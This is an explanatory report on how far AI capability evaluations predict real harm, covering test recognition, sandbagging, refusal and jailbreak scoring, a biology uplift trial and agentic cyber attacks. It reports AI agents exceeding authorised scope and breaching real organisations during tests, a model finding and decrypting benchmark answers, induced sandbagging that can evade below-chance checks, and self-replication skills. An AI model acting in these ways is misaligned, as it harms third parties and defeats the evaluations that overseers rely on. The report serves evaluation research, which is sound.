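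In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. (This is a different group from the one that built the business tasks.) They collected 413 records of evaluations and 333 of ordinary use. The models read each record and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the exchange was meant to get useful work done or to assess the model.

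The result is an AUROC, here the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model did best in each of the three proprietary families.

These scores may partly reflect differences in writing style. Every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. The choice of elicitation questions also affects scores. A set that earlier researchers had chosen for GPT-4.1 lowered some other models' AUROC by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues selected questions separately for each model.

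Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the exchange as an evaluation in less than 5% of their written reasoning in every condition. *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear signs of test awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning, but in only 2.6% of the summaries of that reasoning. An evaluator who sees only summaries could miss about half the cases. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

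Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which written awareness of evaluation had little effect on open-weight reasoning models' behaviour on benchmarks. It also cites tests in which reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to take covert actions, and a study that found models were more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests.

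Some experiments have deliberately induced sandbagging. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models underperformed more when researchers used prompts to strengthen the models' awareness of being tested. This shows that recognizing a test can lower capability scores, but not how often it does so in ordinary tests.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on some BrowseComp questions because it recognized the benchmark. The Decoder reports that the model suspected it was facing a benchmark question, identified the benchmark, and found and decrypted the answers. Anthropic's rerun with the leaks blocked is a direct check on this kind of error.

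Sandbagging is harder to detect. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that knows nothing should get about 25% right by guessing. If it gets only 10 out of 100, it probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to do badly tend to favour a particular answer position instead of avoiding the correct answer. Their scores may therefore not fall below chance. Checking for below-chance scores doesn't help with most planning or agent tests, because an invalid plan looks the same whether the model couldn't find a better one or didn't try.

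### Refusal and the use of models without safeguards

A model that refuses a harmful task gets the same low score as one that can't do it. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) measures both willingness and ability. It has 110 basic tasks, extended to 440 variants, in 11 categories of harm such as fraud and harassment. The agent works with simulated tools and gets credit for each part of the task it completes. A judge model separately checks all of the agent's messages for refusals.

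Without a way of separating willingness from ability, the scores would be misleading. Mistral Large 2 scored 82.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 13.5%, but Claude refused 85.2% of the tasks and Mistral 1.1%. If refused tasks earn almost nothing, then

overall score ≈ (1 − refusal rate) × average score on attempted tasks.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also wrote a harmless version of each task. For example, a task about ordering a forged passport became one about reporting a lost passport to a consulate. Models almost never refused the harmless versions, and Claude scored 82% on them.

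A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, lowered Claude's refusal rate to 16.7% and raised its overall score to 68.7%. On the harmful tasks it attempted, Claude scored 81.9%, almost the same as on the harmless versions of the tasks. This is good evidence that Claude had the ability before the jailbreak.

Scoring only attempted tasks can still distort the result. Before the jailbreak, Claude's average on the few tasks it attempted, inferred from its scores, was up to 91%, higher than on the harmless versions. Those tasks were probably easier or less obviously harmful than the rest. The judge can also miss partial refusals. For example, GPT-4o accepted a request for a post encouraging self-harm but wrote one discouraging it.

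Andriushchenko and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and AgentHarm's tasks need only two to eight tools, so the results reveal little about long operations. In a newer test, OpenAI gives models a difficult or impossible task to see whether they act outside their authorised scope. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. If these results are right, Astra is much less likely than Sol to exceed its instructions. They don't mean that Astra is less able to attack a network, since it solved Zero Energy and Sol did not.

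Evaluators often switch safeguards off to learn what a model can do if the safeguards fail. Someone may find a jailbreak after release, as the AgentHarm experiment showed, and anyone with an open-weight model can retrain it to refuse less. A developer may also give selected customers a less restricted version. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a "railfree" version alongside the final one, presumably for similar reasons.

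Testing a model without its safeguards overestimates what an ordinary user can do with the public version. Evaluators need a separate test of how hard the safeguards are to bypass, ideally with many attempts, because someone with harmful intentions can keep trying.

### Which scores are too low and which are too high

Refusal and sandbagging make a model look less able than it is. Leaked answers make it look more able, while the other distortions can work in either direction:

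| Source of error | Score is too low when | Score is too high when | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness and elicitation | The set-up discards useful information or limits the model | People have built the solution into the harness | Use several harnesses and new tasks |
| Cheating | An attempt counts as a failure although the model could have succeeded honestly | An exploit counts as a success | Close the loophole and rerun |
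| Faulty tasks | Tests reject correct work | Tests accept incomplete work | Review both passes and failures |
| Leaked answers | – | The model remembers or finds the solution | Use private or newer tasks |
| Recognition of the test | The model deliberately does badly | The model uses what it knows about the test | Compare with realistic tasks and inspect the full reasoning |
| Refusal | The model won't attempt the task | – | Use harmless twins or switch safeguards off |

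Scores that are too high are often easier to detect than scores that are too low, because an exploit or a copied answer may appear in the transcript. When a model fails because of its harness, the transcript usually shows only an ordinary failure. OpenAI's researchers saw Sol struggling with simple games, and found the cause only when they examined what the harness had deleted.

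## From test scores to real harmful operations

Even an accurate score describes only what a model did in a test. To conclude that the model could carry out a harmful operation, an evaluator has to make further assumptions, some much better supported than others.

### The chain from a score to harm

The argument starts with success in a test and moves to success in a realistic setting, then to success against people who resist, and finally to harm. For a single attempt,

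P(harm) = r × o × h,

where r is the chance that the operation would work in the real setting if nobody resisted, o is the chance that it still works when defenders respond, and h is the chance that this success causes serious harm. A test score is at best an estimate of r. Suppose that r is 70%, o is 30% and h is 50%. Only about one attempt in ten then causes serious harm, even if the model passed every attempt in the test.

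Tests commonly leave out seven things that a real operation may require:

| Requirement | In a typical test | In a real operation | Term affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access | The agent starts inside the network | The attacker has to get in | r |
| Unclear goals | The task states what counts as success | The attacker has to decide what is worth taking and when to stop | r |
| Physical work | The model only writes text and runs programs | Someone has to handle equipment and materials | r |
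| Money and accounts | The evaluator supplies the computers and pays for tokens | The attacker has to obtain both and keep them | r |
| Active defenders | Nobody responds | Security staff can close routes during the attack | o |
| A cost for being noticed | A failed attempt wastes only tokens | A failed attempt can alert the target or the police | o |
| Weeks of persistence | The attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal | The attacker may have to stay hidden long afterwards | o and h |

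Few operations need all seven. Stealing data from a poorly protected company requires no physical work and may take only hours, while producing a biological weapon depends on physical work. Evidence about one is therefore of little use for judging the other.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on physical work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of the time, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

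Participants received goals without instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the people with models (5.2%) and five of those without (6.6%) completed it.

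With only nine completions in total, this result is compatible with very different effects. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting one to between 17% and 18%.

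Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end of the interval is the most useful part of this estimate because it makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and users. But they chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

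The models did seem to help people get started. For 21 of the 22 tracked steps, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached the step. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. On another task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but those requests were no more likely to be correct. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because hands-on technique is easier to learn by watching.

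### Why benchmarks looked more alarming

Models had done far better on written tests. METR (2026) published reflections by one of the trial's researchers, who notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and even better than experts. (This is a different group from the one that built *DeepPlanning*.)

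Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports a similar result from AISI. Non-experts with models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet.

Writing such a plan resembles holistic planning, whereas the laboratory trial also required people to carry the plan out. The advantage was nearly fivefold for writing plans and roughly 1.4-fold in the trial. These figures come from different studies with different participants, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much harder execution is, though it would fit the idea that execution is now the harder part. AISI also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, which is consistent with the trial, where some novices succeeded with and without models.

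The trial can't show what newer models would do. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in it, became available only for the last two weeks, and models and the software around them have changed since. Users may also have become more skilled. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, particularly if someone connects a model to tools that automate laboratory work.

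In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attempt. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks and let participants complete them separately. Even the nine people who finished the core sequence did not show that they could set up a laboratory or run a whole project alone.

### When an agent does the novice's work

Research by RAND, a US research organisation, on network attacks shows how quickly a result like this can go out of date. In an earlier experiment, people had eight hours to solve capture-the-flag puzzles with help from chatbots released by August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone solved the harder puzzles, even among those with some cybersecurity background.

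In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved each puzzle in under an hour and the whole set for less than $20.

In this second experiment, Sperisen and colleagues ran the agent themselves instead of having novices do it. They used simple prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck. A novice could probably write the same prompts, but might not notice when the agent is stuck. Some novices might also find the software hard to install, as Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge.

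The later experiment used newer models, had them act as agents instead of giving advice, and replaced ordinary participants with researchers. The comparison can't show how much each change contributed, but the move from advice to action is probably important. A person following a chatbot's advice may misunderstand a step or carry it out badly, whereas an agent carries out the step itself, so the user's skill matters much less. In a laboratory, a person still has to do the physical handling unless machines can do it.

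The researchers also saw one model use progress that a different model had left behind on a target, which saved time and money. Evaluators prevent this leak in tests by restoring the target to its starting state. A real system that is only partly repaired after one attack may give a later attacker the same advantage.

The puzzles still provide no evidence about o, because nobody was defending the systems. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include defenders who can detect and respond to an attack.

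### A real cloud system

AISI came closer to a real target by attacking a copy of its own research platform. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, which used several leading models. The copy had no real users or data, but its defences were identical to those of the working platform. An agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information the researcher wasn't allowed to see.

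One model found a way to reach other users' data by combining five separate steps, using less than £150 in tokens. Nobody had planted the flaw, and AISI's engineers hadn't known about it. They thought a routine review would probably have missed it, and they have since fixed it.

This is better evidence for r than success on a simulated network, because the mistakes were real ones made by competent engineers. But it covers only part of an attack, because the agent began as an insider. It also comes from one system at one organisation, and AISI doesn't claim the agent would do as well elsewhere.

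The exercise tested whether monitoring would detect the agent, but not whether a security team would have stopped it. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, so staff at a company with only that kind of system would have had no alerts to respond to. A more advanced system flagged some of the agent's aggressive behaviour as unusual.

Models also produced many false alarms. When AISI had a model read the platform's source code, it rated more problems "high" or "critical" than the other methods did, but many were less serious than rated or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers spent so much time sorting them that this method was the most labour-intensive, even though it was the easiest to set up.

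The UK government had a similar experience when it used models to check public code from nine of its organisations. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some were already known and under control, and people had to review the findings before anyone could act on them. The centre warns that a model with a high benchmark score won't necessarily do as well on real weaknesses.

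An attacker can check whether a suspected flaw is a false alarm by trying to use it. This takes little expert time, but each failed try gives the defenders another chance to notice.

### Getting computers and keeping them

Some feared operations would require a model to keep itself running without an operator. AISI tests the skills involved in self-replication, where a model copies itself to other computers and runs there. According to Transformer, success rates on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

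AISI nevertheless judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. It had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

A model can have a high average success rate across the stages of a process and still be very unlikely to complete the whole process. If replication requires four stages, and a model succeeds at three of them 90% of the time and at the fourth only 5% of the time, its average is about 69%, but its chance of completing all four is below 4%.

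AISI made this judgement when it still estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months, so the judgement predates Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. A model that can break into more systems might obtain computing resources more easily. The obstacle also matters less when a person runs the operation, because that person can pay for the computers and open the accounts.

### Defenders who respond

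There is little public evidence about agents facing an active defence. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by the vendor Alias Robotics, claims that an automated defender that changed the network's settings during the attack reduced the attackers' success rate to between 0% and 55%. The article also promotes the company's own software, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Even if the figure is accurate, the range is so wide that the success rate must depend heavily on the network and the defence.

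GPT-6 Astra was also barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection when Irregular tested both models. If defenders can respond quickly, a large improvement in r could therefore bring a much smaller improvement in r × o. But defenders have to notice the attack before they can respond, and AISI's cloud exercise suggests that basic monitoring may not be enough.

### Agents that attacked real targets

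In 2026, several organisations' own agents attacked real targets during tests, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) recounts:

- In a cyber evaluation at AISI, agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task.
- OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
- Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.
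- Reuters, citing The Information, reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing.

These incidents show that agents can gain unauthorised access to real systems. The operators hadn't intended these attacks, and a person who set out to cause harm could presumably choose a target and a prompt more carefully. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, so the breach did not require Astra's abilities.

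They give no success rate, because nobody has published how many real systems the agents tried and failed to enter. At AISI, the harmful actions occurred in a small number of runs. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations afterwards, and by October it had tightened its internet access controls and begun monitoring evaluations in real time.

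In these incidents, the agents exceeded their instructions, which is a different danger from misuse. Test results conflict on whether the newest models do this more or less often. In OpenAI's test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol often did. In AISI's simulated cyber evaluations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI used a language model to simulate all the results of the agent's actions and switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. The two tests used different scenarios, so Astra may behave well in one kind of situation and badly in another.

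### Attacks by criminals and states

Criminals and states have since used agents to cause harm deliberately. In November, the FBI warned in *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) of a freely available harness that attackers have used since at least August. The harness connects to models from several companies and automates much of an intrusion after a person sets the objective. Some attacks went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole personal data on about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

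These attacks included getting in from outside, a step that AISI's range accidentally omitted. They also didn't depend on the most capable models. The FBI says attackers mostly used DeepSeek's relatively cheap Flash models. It also says the harness requires little technical expertise, although some of its known users are highly skilled state groups.

*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. CISA emphasises that these frameworks add speed and scale but use known methods against known kinds of weakness. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC likewise expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing their goals much.

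For a few campaigns, there are rough counts of attempts and successes. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* relays these figures from security companies:

| Campaign | Targets | Known compromised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage group | More than 200 organisations | At least 9 | About 4.5% |
| Attack through a software supplier | More than 2,250 customers | At least 162 | About 7% |

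The shares are rough because both counts in each row are minimums and some victims may not know that an attacker got in. For the second campaign, the FBI says the supplier's compromise enabled access to more than 2,250 customers, whereas iAfrica reports that the attackers tried to reach that many. Even so, 4.5% and 7% are a useful contrast with the perfect scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The attackers probably used weaker models, and their targets had defenders, but a low success rate still gave them many victims.

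Harm appears to be growing. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. It also mentions a major attack on a UK government department. But the number of reports is not a direct count of attacks, and victims may have been more likely to look for signs of AI after the public warnings.

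### The case that tests overstate the danger

The seven requirements that tests leave out all make a real operation harder. A company that provides a model to the public can also keep the model's safeguards on, monitor how people use it and close an attacker's account.

In a statement quoted by Mathur, AISI itself lists what still separates its Zero Energy result from effective use by an attacker. The attacker would have to deal with the provider's safeguards and monitoring, use the model's ability to gain initial access, and avoid or outpace any security team.

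The gap between the written biology tests and the laboratory trial supports this interpretation most clearly, and AISI's judgement on self-replication also supports it.

### The case that tests understate the danger

An evaluator runs a model a fixed number of times on a target that someone else has chosen, whereas an attacker can run it more often, spend more and look for a weaker target. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's Haigh said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks.

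An attacker can also guide the model when it gets stuck. Help Net Security points out that AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. In AISI's cloud exercise, a security researcher approved each of the model's actions and pursued the best leads by hand. The researcher found the same hidden fault as the autonomous agent, so the exercise doesn't show that guidance improves results.

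Closing accounts doesn't stop attackers from using open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers. AISI found that the lag between open-weight models and the leading models on its cyber tests had narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Testing a closed model therefore also gives an early indication of what anyone may be able to run later. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, but still concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

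Each reading can be right for different operations. An attacker who wants money from any of a thousand companies can ignore the well-defended ones, so a test on one well-defended network may understate the danger. Breaking into a particular well-defended network, or doing skilled laboratory work, involves most of the obstacles that tests remove. For cyber attacks, AISI calls evaluations an imperfect measure of real-world impact but considers the rate of improvement a sign of growing risk.

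### When another attempt helps

How much retries help depends on what happens after a failure. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds before anyone stops it, and u the chance that it fails without anyone noticing. The remaining possibility is that defenders notice the failed attempt and end the operation. The attacker then succeeds on attempt j only after j − 1 unnoticed failures, which has probability s × u^(j−1). Adding these up for k attempts gives

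P(success within k attempts) = s(1 − u^k)/(1 − u).

If defenders never notice a failed attempt, u is 1 − s and the formula becomes pass@k. If they notice every failed attempt, u is 0 and only the first attempt counts, which is pass@1.

Suppose that an attacker has a 30% chance per attempt against a real network, which was the success rate of the first version of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the simulated network built by AISI:

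| Share of failures that defenders notice | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 30% | 73% | 81% |
| 50% | 30% | 46% | 46% |
| All | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If defenders notice half of the failures, the attacker gains almost nothing from attempts 6 to 20. Even a 10% chance of noticing each failure limits the attacker's overall chance of success to about 81%, however many attempts follow. Detection can therefore greatly reduce the danger without making any single attempt harder, but only if defenders can also end the operation, for example by removing the attacker's access and repairing the flaw.

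An operation that must stay hidden depends on pass^k, the chance of succeeding on every one of k attempts. If an intruder has a 95% chance of going unnoticed each day, the chance of lasting three weeks is 0.95^21, or about 34%. At 99% a day, it is about 81%. A test that ends when the agent obtains a password doesn't measure how long the agent could go unnoticed.

Attackers can also retry on different targets, since a failure at one company doesn't automatically alert the next. At the espionage group's rate of about 4.5% per organisation, an attacker who tries 50 similar organisations has about a 90% chance of getting into at least one. But an operation that needs access to three particular organisations would succeed only about once in 11,000 tries. Warnings can make the attempts less independent. The FBI's alert included signs of compromise that other organisations can look for, so detecting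 one attack may make later ones easier to catch.

Retries also help less when every attempt fails for the same reason. The novices in the laboratory trial could repeat each task as often as they wanted for eight weeks without penalty, but about 94% didn't complete the core sequence.
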